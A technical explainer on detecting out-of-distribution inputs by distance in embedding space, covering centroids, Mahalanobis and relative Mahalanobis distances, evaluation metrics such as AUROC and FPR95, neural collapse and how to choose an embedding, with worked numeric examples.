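# Detecting unfamiliar inputs by distance in embedding space: centroids, prototypes and multimodal agents

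## What distance in an embedding space can reveal

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning system's known examples. A model that sorts photographs of cats and dogs will eventually receive a photograph of an airplane, and software that files invoices will receive a medical report. One family of methods uses distance to detect such inputs. The model turns each input into a list of numbers that marks a point in a space, and the system flags inputs whose points are far from those of the known examples. It can then hold the input back or pass it to a person before acting on it. Engineers can apply the method to photographs, sentences and rows of a table, and to agents, which are systems that take actions such as clicking a button or moving a robot arm.

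### Embeddings, centroids and prototypes

An input's embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent it, and each number in the list is called a feature. In a neural network that classifies images, a picture passes through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Researchers usually take the embedding from the second-to-last layer, just before the network scores the possible labels. Embeddings are long: Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used embeddings of 2,560 numbers from the language model Qwen3-4B. Each of these embeddings is a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions. The distance between two points is calculated with the same arithmetic as on a sheet of paper.

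Training brings similar inputs close together. The last layer of a typical classifier can separate groups of points only with flat boundaries, so the layers before it must learn to move cats to one region and dogs to another. Some methods train for closeness directly. The network in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) assigns a new example to the class whose average embedding is nearest, and training adjusts the network so that this tends to be the right class. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018) describes the outcome as a space in which examples of the same class lie close together and far from those of other classes.

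Distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to what images show. Shifting a photograph of a dog slightly to the left changes most of its pixel values, though the dog is the same. Conversely, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an image may differ little from others in its pixels and a great deal in the learned space. But a model learns to separate only what its training task rewards it for separating, so two inputs that are close in one model's embedding space may not be close in another's.

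A centroid is the mean of a group of embeddings. For N examples with embeddings z₁ to z_N, the centroid is μ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N) / N, which averages each feature separately. Labelled examples give one centroid per class, while unlabelled examples give a single centroid for the whole collection. A prototype is any stored point that represents a group of examples, whether or not it is their average. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to place a picture near its description. They embedded a short sentence for each class, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and used the resulting point as the prototype for all pictures of that class.

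### The detector in four steps

An operator builds the detector from a reference set, which is the collection of known examples that will define what counts as familiar.

1. The operator runs every example in the reference set through the model and stores the embeddings.
2. The operator summarises the stored embeddings, in the simplest case by a centroid for each class or one for the whole set, often together with a measure of how widely the points scatter.
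3. When a new input arrives, the model embeds it and the detector computes a distance score, for instance the distance to the nearest centroid.
4. The detector compares the score with a threshold and flags the input if the score is at or above it.

Suppose embeddings have only two features, and the reference set contains (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2). Their centroid is (2, 2), and each of them is exactly 1 away from it. A new input at (5, 6) differs from the centroid by 3 in one feature and by 4 in the other, so its distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. A detector with a threshold of 1.5 flags this input but passes one at (2.5, 2.5), whose distance is about 0.7.

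Published detectors vary each of these steps. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) replaced the straight-line distance with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap in units of the data's own spread in each direction. They also negated the distance, so that a high score means a familiar input. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) state explicitly in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large comparison of detectors, that the threshold depends on the case. Barkley and colleagues tested two detectors that need neither labels nor retraining of the model, and both performed well on the embeddings of strong pretrained models. One of the two measures distance from a single overall mean.

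### Why a classifier's own confidence is not enough

A classifier can assign a high probability to its answer even when the input belongs to none of its classes, so the probability alone is not enough to flag unfamiliar inputs. The network computes a raw score for each class. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the shares add up to 100%. Raw scores of 2 for cat and 1 for dog give cat 73%, and raw scores of 4 and 0 give it 98%. No share is left over for "neither". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a cat-and-dog classifier may label an airplane with high confidence because the airplane happens to have a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

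A classifier can be highly confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Barkley and colleagues say newer models, including image classifiers and large language models, are also overconfident in this way. Distances to centroids don't have to sum to a fixed total, as class probabilities do, so an input can lie far from every centroid at once.

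Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that classifiers tend to assign lower probabilities to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones they classify correctly. A detector can therefore often separate the two groups by confidence alone, even when the percentages are misleading. To be useful, a distance detector has to do better than this fairly good method, which requires almost no extra computation.

### Unfamiliar relative to what

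An input is unfamiliar only relative to other data. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a photograph of a car is out of distribution for a collection of animal pictures. Similarly, a sentence unrelated to films is out of distribution for a model that rates film reviews. Zhang and colleagues formally define one distribution as out of distribution relative to another if the regions that contain nearly all of its probability contain almost none of the other's.

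The operator chooses the first distribution, which need not match the model's training data. Ming and colleagues say this explicitly for CLIP, where the familiar classes are those of the task at hand. CLIP's training data very probably contained many cars, but if a veterinary practice uses the model to sort pictures of pets, a car is still an unfamiliar input and the detector should flag it. If the practice forgets to include photographs taken at night in its reference set, the detector may also flag pets photographed at night, even if the model recognises them perfectly well.

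### Kinds of shift

An input can differ from the reference set through a semantic shift or a covariate shift. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class outside the reference set. If a cat-and-dog classifier receives an airplane, for example, every label it could give is wrong. In a covariate shift, the input's appearance or origin changes but its correct label stays valid, as with a blurry photograph of a dog. Other examples from Li and colleagues are the changes from handwritten to typed characters and from natural images to cartoons.

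Researchers disagree about what a detector should do with a covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count the blurry dog as in-distribution and want the detector to accept it, because they think a good classifier should cope with blur. But an operator whose hospital has just bought a new scanner may prefer an alarm. A simple distance score is not enough to decide whether to raise one, because it measures how far an embedding has moved but not the cause.

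Near and far OOD describe how closely an unfamiliar input resembles the reference set. For a reference set of dogs, a wolf is near and a handwritten digit is far. In the standard tests for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes and birds, Zhang and colleagues use pictures of other objects as near OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far OOD. Resemblance is harder to judge for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so they sorted its test sets by how well detectors did on them. "Near" therefore partly means "difficult" for ImageNet, and a lower result on the near group is expected.

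### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers judge a detector by running it on inputs whose origin they know. Suppose five familiar inputs have distance scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and five unfamiliar inputs have scores of 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The five unfamiliar and five familiar scores make 25 pairs. The unfamiliar inputs at 5, 6 and 7 each score higher than every familiar input except the one at 8, which makes 12 pairs in the right order. Those at 9 and 10 score higher than all five familiar inputs, which adds 10 pairs. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 88%, compared with 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect detector.

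FPR95 does need a threshold, which the tester sets so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar inputs. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector then also accepts, so lower is better. With only five familiar inputs, 95% means all of them, so the threshold has to lie just above 8. The detector therefore accepts the unfamiliar inputs at 5, 6 and 7, and the FPR95 is 3/5, or 60%. Without the unusual familiar input at 8, this detector would be perfect on both measures.

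The abbreviation stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". Much of this literature counts an accepted familiar input as a true positive. A false positive is then an unfamiliar input that the detector missed, and a false negative is a false alarm, meaning a familiar input that the detector flagged. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) defined the measure this way in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. The terms are easy to misread, because most readers would take a "positive" to be an alarm.

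Zhang and colleagues reverse the labels and treat the unfamiliar input as the positive. Read literally, their version sets the threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and counts the familiar ones it flags by mistake. On the toy list, the threshold drops to 5 and the only familiar input at or above it scores 8, so the result is 20%. The same ten scores can thus give 60% or 20% for a metric with the same name, and a comparison between papers means little unless the reader knows which version each uses. AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, swapping the labels and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged.

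Both measures also depend heavily on the test. The confidence baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel had an AUROC of 95% when a CIFAR-10 classifier received photographs of scenes. The AUROC was only 61% when a program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, received sentences from weblogs, which are close in style to newspaper text. Ming and colleagues tested one CLIP model on the same four sources of unfamiliar images and changed only the familiar classes. The average FPR95 was 0.08% when the familiar classes were car models and 32.58% when they were 100 classes from ImageNet.

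### Early history

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis developed his distance measure through work in anthropology. In a 1925 paper he examined how closely Anglo-Indians resembled the caste groups of Bengal. As The Wire recounts, he combined comparisons of single physical traits into one number, a "caste distance" that was small for similar groups. He gave the measure its general form in *On the Generalised Distance in Statistics* (1936). Salehi and colleagues trace interest in anomaly detection to 1969, when an outlier was defined as a sample that deviates markedly from the others around it. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed their confidence baseline for deep learning in 2016. A year later Liang and colleagues improved on it by rescaling the softmax and slightly altering each input, which in one test cut the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Lee and colleagues then used distance. From the features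 of a trained classifier, they computed a mean for each class and one shared measure of spread, and scored each input by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest class. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar data and photographs of scenes were unfamiliar, their method caught 90.9% of unfamiliar inputs, compared with 45.6% for the method of Liang and colleagues (an FPR95 of 9.1% compared with 54.4%). Distance alone did not produce gains of this kind. In another of their tests, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the plain distance score caught 54.5%, while the older method caught 86.6%. The distance score did better than the older method only when they also altered the inputs or combined distances from several layers. With both additions it caught 96.4%.

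### Two claims to test

Anyone who installs such a detector relies on two claims, that distance finds unfamiliar inputs and that the warning comes before errors appear. AUROC and FPR95 test the first claim directly, although Li and colleagues argue that a faraway embedding and an input from another source are different things. Success on the first claim does not guarantee the second, and Hendrycks and Gimpel already treated detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate problems. A model may label the blurry dog correctly, so that the warning prevents no error, or it may mislabel a sharp photograph whose score is ordinary.

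A test of the second claim therefore has to record the model's errors as well as its scores. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) does this for a language model that detects security flaws in code. The study measures how far each test sample lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data, sorts the samples by distance into ten equal groups, and computes the error rate in each. It repeats the analysis for code from other projects, code from other periods, and code with unseen flaw patterns. If distance predicts errors, the error rate should increase from the nearest group to the farthest. For a robot, the score must also rise early enough for someone to stop the arm.

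## Choosing the embedding

A distance detector can respond only to differences that its embedding represents, so the operator has to choose the embedding before the distance. The operator must decide whether to use the acting model's own features or those of a separate encoder, a model used only to turn inputs into embeddings. They must also decide whether to use an encoder trained on one labelled task or on broad data, which layer to read, and whether to leave the features as they are or train them for detection.

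### The acting model's features or a separate encoder

The acting model is the one whose mistakes the operator wants to prevent, such as the classifier that files the invoices or the agent that pays them. Its features are closely tied to its decisions, since two inputs with nearly the same embedding in the second-to-last layer will get nearly the same answer. Using these features also adds almost no extra computation, because the model already produces them.

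A separate encoder takes extra computation, but it can represent differences that the acting model discards. The operator can also replace the acting model without rebuilding the reference set.

The operator of an agent built on a closed model usually can't access the model's internal features, because the company that runs it returns only text or actions. The operator therefore has to embed the same inputs with another encoder. The score then depends on what that encoder represents, which may have little to do with what makes the agent fail. Suppose an agent pays scanned invoices. An image encoder may place a new supplier's invoice far from the centroid because it is printed on yellow paper, even though the agent reads it without trouble. If another supplier writes one thousand two hundred and fifty as "1.250", the embedding may hardly change, and the agent may pay 1.25.

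*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes the same mismatch between CLIP and an image classifier. A classifier that relies on texture or background can be confident about an image that shares these with a familiar class, even if CLIP places the image far away. The classifier's features may also easily separate images that CLIP places nearby. CLIP is also poor at distinguishing aircraft variants or flower species. In factory inspection, models like CLIP represent the type of object more than its defects, so a scratched part can lie close to a clean one. The paper lists these as limits of CLIP distances but does not measure how often they cause a wrong score.

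### A supervised or a broadly pretrained encoder

A supervised encoder learns from labelled examples of one task, so it may discard differences that do not matter for that task. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), this loss is especially severe when all the training data come from a single domain, such as one type of medical scan. The features then vary in only a few directions, and an input that differs in any other way may look ordinary. To counter this, the paper trains the encoder with guidance from a second model, the teacher.

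Broadly pretrained encoders keep more of this variation. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested CLIP and DINOv2, an image encoder trained on unlabeled images. They froze both encoders and trained a final linear classifier on each of four image collections. With DINOv2, a Mahalanobis distance on embeddings scaled to equal length was among the best detectors of far OOD images for three of the four collections. With CLIP, the best detectors varied more between collections.

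Broad pretraining has a disadvantage too. An encoder that has learned about foxes, wolves and coyotes has a region for each of them. If an engineer fine-tunes it (continues its training) on a task that includes only dogs, the boundary around "dog" may enclose all four animals. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest this is one reason fine-tuned models need different detectors from models trained from scratch. A broad encoder is still the safer starting point for an operator who cannot predict how unfamiliar inputs will differ.

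### Which layer to read

The early layers of an image network respond mostly to colour, edges and texture, and the later layers to whole objects. A change of scanner may therefore show clearly in an early layer and hardly at all in the last one, while an unknown class of object may show only in a late layer. An operator who measures distance in only one layer may miss changes that show mainly in others.

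Several studies found useful information before the last layer. In deeper networks, *TrustMix* (2026) obtained a better signal from Mahalanobis distances on intermediate features than from the last layer alone. It measured the distance after each major stage of a convolutional network and after every block of a transformer. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) improved detection by up to 10% on far OOD and over 7% on near OOD by adding selected middle layers of pretrained models. It chose the layers with an entropy-based measure that picks those adding the most new information and needs no unfamiliar examples. These gains were for confidence-based detectors, so a distance detector may gain more or less.

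The operator can compute a distance at each of several layers and average them, or learn a weight for each layer from examples of unfamiliar inputs. The learned weights may fit only those examples. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) shows that the same weighting method gave more weight to shallow layers for one medical image collection, middle layers for another, and deep layers for ImageNet. A plain average doesn't depend on such examples, but layers that don't help distinguish unfamiliar inputs will dilute the score.

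### Frozen features or features trained for detection

Frozen features come from a trained model that is used without further training. Using them requires no labels and no access to the training process. When the familiar data change, the operator only has to recompute the centroids.

Training a network for detection can separate familiar and unfamiliar inputs more widely. One approach is to train it on real or artificial unfamiliar examples. *BootOOD* (2025) generates artificial examples from the features of familiar inputs and trains a separate output branch on both, to limit interference with the branch that assigns labels. Real examples are harder to choose because no collection can represent every input that might arrive.

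Another approach pulls each class into a tighter cluster and needs no unfamiliar examples. Tighter clusters leave more empty space around them, which seems useful for a distance detector. However, ordinary training already tightens clusters, sometimes to an extreme, and researchers disagree about whether this helps.

### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse, a pattern that appears in the last layers of a classifier when training continues long after the network has learned its examples.

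1. The network first learns to put the training examples on the correct side of each boundary. Within a class, the embeddings still vary with such things as pose and colour.
2. Training continues after almost every label is right, because raising the probability of the correct label from 99% to 99.9% still reduces the training penalty.
3. The embeddings of each class shrink towards their centroid, and the spread within the class approaches zero.
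4. The centroids move to equal distances from the overall mean and to equal angles from each other. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1). Three centroids form an equilateral triangle, with angles of 120°, and ten are about 96° apart.
5. The weights that the last layer uses for each class line up with that class's centroid, so that classifying an input amounts to finding the nearest centroid.

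An embedding that groups each class more tightly might help detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose cats lie around 0 on a line and dogs around 10, each with a standard deviation of 2. An unfamiliar input at 5 is 2.5 standard deviations from both centers. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.5, the same input is 10 standard deviations away and much easier to detect.

The example assumes that the unfamiliar input stays at 5. In practice it passes through the same layers, which have learned to discard whatever does not separate cats from dogs, and it may end up in one of the clusters. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that this compression is why detectors miss simple geometric patterns. A detector that takes its reference set from the training data faces another risk. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that collapse often occurs on the training examples but not on new ones. The measured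 spread will then be too small, so ordinary new inputs will seem far away.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of collapse. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other image collections. Between the encoder and the final classifier they inserted two layers with fixed weights that force the embeddings to collapse, and they trained the encoder with a penalty that keeps its embeddings apart. For a VGG17 network, detection was better at the collapsed layers, with an FPR95 of 65.1% against 87.6% at the encoder. The encoder was better for learning new tasks. A classifier trained on its embeddings mislabelled 41.9% of images from the new collections, against 66.4% with the collapsed embeddings.

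These results are limited evidence for choosing an embedding for distance-based detection. Harun and colleagues scored inputs with the energy score, which combines the classifier's raw class scores, rather than with a distance. Even the better layer let through almost two thirds of the unfamiliar images. They found a correlation of 0.77 between collapse and detection across the layers of a single network, but later layers differ from earlier ones in other ways too. In their small vision transformer, the full method reduced the FPR95 from 90.2% to 83.2% even though the spread within classes was slightly larger than in the ordinary network.

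The papers even disagree about an earlier experiment in which Haas and colleagues scaled all embeddings to the same length. Harun and colleagues cite it as evidence that scaling improves detection by causing collapse, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* takes it to show that collapse harms detection and that scaling repairs part of the harm.

### The CenterLoss experiment

CenterLoss tightens clusters during training by penalising the distance between each embedding and the centre of its class. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested whether it helps a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, using CIFAR-10 images as the familiar data and a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. Ray joined 128 features from a middle stage of the network to 512 from the last stage, passed them through a further layer, scaled the resulting embeddings to equal length, and measured the Mahalanobis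 distance to the nearest class.

A small network, the calibration head, computed the final score from the distance, the input's greatest similarity to any class mean, and the spread of the classifier's probabilities. It was trained on familiar images, random noise and 5,000 photographs of house numbers. The tests used other house-number photographs, 50 classes of CIFAR-100 that do not correspond to any CIFAR-10 class, and random noise. The table gives the AUROC for each.

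| Version | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, with CenterLoss | 91.63% | 89.55% | 99.80% | 93.66% |
| Both stages, without CenterLoss | 93.72% | 90.79% | 100.00% | 94.83% |
| Last stage only, with CenterLoss | 89.88% | 89.67% | 98.57% | 92.70% |
| Both stages, with CenterLoss, no house numbers in calibration | 92.22% | 89.14% | 99.97% | 93.77% |

Removing CenterLoss raised the average by 1.17 percentage points, while classification accuracy fell from 93.4% to 93.1%. Ray suggests this is because tight clusters leave less room between classes or make the estimate of the data's spread unstable. The experiment does not test either explanation.

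The version without CenterLoss ran only once. Five runs with CenterLoss averaged 93.37% and ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%. The run without it scored higher than all five, but the gain is only about half the difference between the best and worst of those runs. This is a reason not to add CenterLoss by default, but only weak evidence that it generally does harm.

Using only the last stage, without the middle one, lowered detection performance by 1.75 points on house numbers but not on CIFAR-100. One would expect this, because house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in texture and layout, while CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs of other objects. This comparison also used only one seed.

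Two other claims in the paper are doubtful. Ray writes that leaving house numbers out of calibration reduced the AUROC on house numbers to 89.14%, but that is the CIFAR-100 figure. On house numbers, it rose from 91.63% to 92.22%. The paper also reports a large advantage over an ordinary Mahalanobis detector, which averaged 67.9%. That detector used a weaker classifier, with 87.1% accuracy, and had no house numbers to learn from, so the gap does not measure the benefit of using several layers.

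### Which detectors suit which embeddings

The disagreement over collapse is easier to understand if different detectors benefit from different embeddings. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this with 22 scores, half computed from the classifier's outputs and half from its embeddings. Their two main kinds of network were VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch in three ways, and a pretrained vision transformer that was then fine-tuned. Each network was trained on one of four datasets of small images, with five random seeds per setting. They ranked the scores by how well they kept unfamiliar images from being accepted ahead of correctly classified familiar ones, and used statistical tests to find which scores tied for best.

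They measured how close each unfamiliar collection was to the familiar one with CLIP embeddings and four distances:

- the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and spreads of the two collections
- the kernel inception distance, which compares similarities between pairs of images within and across the collections
- the average distance from an unfamiliar image to the nearest class centroid
- the average distance from an unfamiliar image to the nearest class description in words.

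A clustering algorithm then sorted the collections into near, middle and far groups. The distances can rank the collections differently. House numbers had the largest Fréchet distance from CIFAR-10 (0.70) but a moderate centroid distance (0.86), and the algorithm placed them in the middle group. Photographs of places had a slightly smaller Fréchet distance (0.64) but the largest centroid distance (1.15), and were placed in the far group. Three versions of CLIP ranked the collections similarly by the image-only distances. The distance to descriptions was unreliable, and for CIFAR-100 two versions gave partly opposite rankings.

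The best scores depended on both the network and the closeness of the images.

| Unfamiliar images | VGG-13, trained from scratch | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy and highest raw class score | No consistent winner |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD and energy | Kernel reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD and NNGuide | pNML, residual and ViM |

CTM, which measures the angle between an embedding and the closest class's weights, did well on VGG-13, a strongly collapsed network. In a collapsed network those weights point towards the centroids, so CTM is nearly a centroid detector. fDBD uses the distance to the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide adjusts the classifier's score by the input's similarity to stored examples.

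The vision transformer had collapsed much less, and its weights pointed in quite different directions from its centroids. The reconstruction error and the residual did well there. Both measure how much of a new embedding lies outside the main directions in which familiar embeddings vary, without using the class centroids. ViM adds the residual to the raw class scores, and pNML estimates how easily a small update of the last layer could change the prediction.

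The ranking of detection scores on small images is a poor guide to their ranking on large ones. Mahalanobis distance seldom tied for best in these small-image tests, even with embeddings scaled to equal length. But on 47 larger models trained on ImageNet, it was the best single score in 34% of cases with scaled embeddings and in 6% without scaling.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict good detectors from measurements of collapse alone, without any unfamiliar data. They trained the predictor on VGG-13 and had it recommend a shortlist for each ResNet-18 network. The best detector on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest fixed choice and the best of all 22. But on the vision transformers, random shortlists of the same size did better than the predictor's, and on the ImageNet models they did almost as well. Finding the best detector on a shortlist also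 requires unfamiliar examples.

### A procedure for selecting the embedding

An operator therefore has to compare embeddings on data like those the system will receive. The comparison can follow these steps.

1. The operator divides the familiar data into a reference set, a set for comparing embeddings and a set for the final test. Near-duplicates, such as frames from one video, stay in the same part.
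2. The operator collects several kinds of unfamiliar input, both near and far, and includes covariate shifts if they should raise an alarm. At least one whole kind stays aside for the final test. Ray tested on different house-number photographs from those used in calibration, but they came from the same source, so the result does not show how the calibrated detector handles a new kind of input.
3. For each candidate encoder and layer, the operator builds the detector from the reference set and computes the AUROC and FPR95 for every kind of unfamiliar input separately. A good average can hide one kind that the detector misses almost completely. Trying two or three distance scores with each candidate prevents a good embedding from losing because of an unsuitable score.
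4. If a candidate involves training, the operator repeats it with several random seeds and compares the difference between candidates with the variation between seeds.
5. If the encoder is separate from the acting model, the operator also runs the acting model on the comparison inputs and checks whether its errors become more frequent as the distance grows. This is the only step that can reveal the mismatch in the invoice example.
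6. The operator fixes the encoder, layer and score, and runs the final test once on the reserved data. If the result leads to another change of embedding, the reserved inputs have become tuning data, and the next final test needs a different kind.

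## Measuring distance to class centroids

After choosing an embedding, the operator has to decide how to measure the distance from a new input to the class centroids. This choice alone can change which of two inputs looks more unfamiliar. The usual options are Euclidean, cosine, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis distance. They differ mainly in how they treat the length of an embedding and the spread of the reference set.

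### Euclidean and cosine distance

Let z be the embedding of a new input and μ_c the centroid of class c. The Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

d(z, μ_c) = ‖z − μ_c‖

The bars stand for length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared features. The detector computes the distance to every class and takes the smallest as the distance score.

A gap of 1 counts the same in every feature, whatever its normal range. Suppose one feature runs from −50 to 50 among familiar inputs and another from −0.1 to 0.1. A new input with a value of 1 in the second feature is unlike any of them, but ordinary variation in the first feature will affect the distance far more.

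Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the embedding and the centroid:

d_cos(z, μ_c) = 1 − (z · μ_c) / (‖z‖ ‖μ_c‖)

The dot product z · μ_c multiplies matching features and adds the results. Cosine distance is 0 if z and μ_c point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Doubling every feature of an input leaves its cosine distance unchanged, so the measure cannot detect an input that is unusual only in its length. Like Euclidean distance, it ignores how spread out the familiar inputs are.

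### Mahalanobis distance and the shared covariance matrix

Mahalanobis distance corrects for this scatter. If the features vary independently, the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by its feature's variance. A difference of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance if the feature's variance is 4, and 16 if the variance is 0.25.

Features often vary together, and the covariance matrix S records this. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and each other entry shows how far two features rise and fall together. To estimate it, the operator subtracts from every embedding the centroid of its own class and averages the products of the resulting deviations:

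S = (1/N) × the sum over all N examples of (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ

In this formula c is the class of example i, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then

M_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from a centroid at (0, 0). But their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 1.05 and 20, because the second point is high on one feature and low on the other, which is rare when the features are so strongly correlated.

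The matrix S is shared, meaning that one matrix describes the scatter around every centroid. The complete procedure has four steps.

1. The operator computes the centroid of each class in the reference set.
2. The operator computes S from the deviations of all examples from their own centroids.
3. The operator inverts S, after stabilising it if necessary, and stores the result.
4. For each new input, the detector computes M_c(z) for every class and returns the smallest value.

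A detector based on Euclidean or cosine distance needs only the first and last steps, with its own formula in place of M_c(z).

### Estimating the covariance matrix

A covariance matrix is much harder to estimate than a centroid because it has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries for d features. With 1,024 features, that is 524,800 entries, compared with 1,024 numbers in each centroid.

With N examples in C classes, the deviations from the class centroids cover at most N − C independent directions. If the reference set has 500 examples in ten classes, the estimated variance is exactly zero in more than half of the 1,024 directions. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, because inverting it would mean dividing by zero.

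A somewhat larger reference set removes the zero variances, but estimates of the smallest variances still tend to be too low, and dividing by them exaggerates the distance. For normally distributed embeddings with 1,024 features, using about 2,000 examples roughly doubles the average squared distance of familiar inputs outside the set. With a million examples, the excess is about 0.1%. The examples used for the estimate don't show this problem, so the operator has to check the distances on other familiar inputs.

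Shrinkage reduces the error by mixing the estimate with a simpler matrix:

S_λ = (1 − λ) S + λ v I

Here v is the average variance of the features, and I is the identity matrix. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, while λ = 1 gives every direction the same variance and so ranks inputs in the same order as Euclidean distance. An operator with few examples can choose a λ between 0 and 1, such as the one for which a normal distribution best fits familiar examples outside the reference set.

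Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, used a simpler version and added 0.001 to every variance. This is a strong correction for their embeddings, which they had scaled to length one. The squared features of such an embedding add up to 1, so the variances add up to at most 1. With 1,024 features, the average variance is therefore less than the 0.001 added.

Another option is to keep only the diagonal of S, which leaves 1,024 variances to estimate but would miss the broken pattern at (1, −1) in the earlier example. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) used a diagonal matrix and still detected more unfamiliar images on average than Lee and colleagues' full-matrix method. Its detector also used a different distance and the classifier's raw scores, so the result does not show that the diagonal matrix was better.

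Sharing one matrix also reduces the data needed, but it assumes that every class scatters the same way. In *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection*, Dua, Yang and colleagues (2022) tried separate matrices. Their model predicted a child's sex from a hand X-ray, and the unfamiliar inputs were hand X-rays at other brightness levels. A clustering algorithm divided the reference set into eight groups, each with its own covariance matrix. The average AUROC was 81.7% with this method, 82.1% with two classes sharing a matrix, and 67.8% with the classifier's confidence. Separate matrices did not improve detection in this test, but clustering removed the need for class labels.

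The result also depends strongly on the size of the change, which the averages don't show. With the shared matrix, the AUROC was 55.4% for images 1.2 times as bright as normal, 81.6% at twice the brightness and 99.2% at 6.5 times.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

In 2021 Ren and colleagues proposed subtracting a second distance, measured from the mean of the whole reference set:

R(z) = min_c M_c(z) − M_all(z)

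M_all(z) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean. The operator computes its covariance matrix from deviations around that mean, ignoring class labels. Gomes and colleagues explain that the subtraction reduces the influence of features that familiar and unfamiliar inputs share. Embeddings of dog photographs, for example, may vary with the lighting. Unusual lighting increases both distances, so its effect largely cancels out, while a mismatch with every known breed remains.

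The method requires at least two classes. With only one, the class mean equals the overall mean and the two covariance matrices are identical, so every score is zero.

### An example with two classes

Suppose two equally common classes have centroids at (0, 0) and (6, 0). Within each class, the first feature has variance 4, the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. Point P is at (3, 0), halfway between the centroids. Point Q is at (0, 2), directly above the first centroid.

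| Distance score | P = (3, 0) | Q = (0, 2) | More unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3 | 2 | P |
| Squared Mahalanobis | 2.25 | 16 | Q |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 2.25 | −0.69 | P |

The Euclidean distance from P to each centroid is 3, and the distance from Q to the nearer one is 2. But P differs from the centroids only in the first feature, where familiar inputs vary widely, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 3²/4 = 2.25. Q differs from the nearer centroid only in the second feature, where a gap of 2 is four standard deviations, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/0.25 = 16.

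For the relative score, the overall mean is (3, 0). The first feature's overall variance is 13, which is the within-class variance of 4 plus 3² = 9, since each centroid lies 3 from the overall mean. The second feature's variance is still 0.25. P is at the overall mean, so its relative score is still 2.25. Q's squared distance from the overall mean is 3²/13 + 2²/0.25, or about 16.69, so its relative score is 16 − 16.69 = −0.69.

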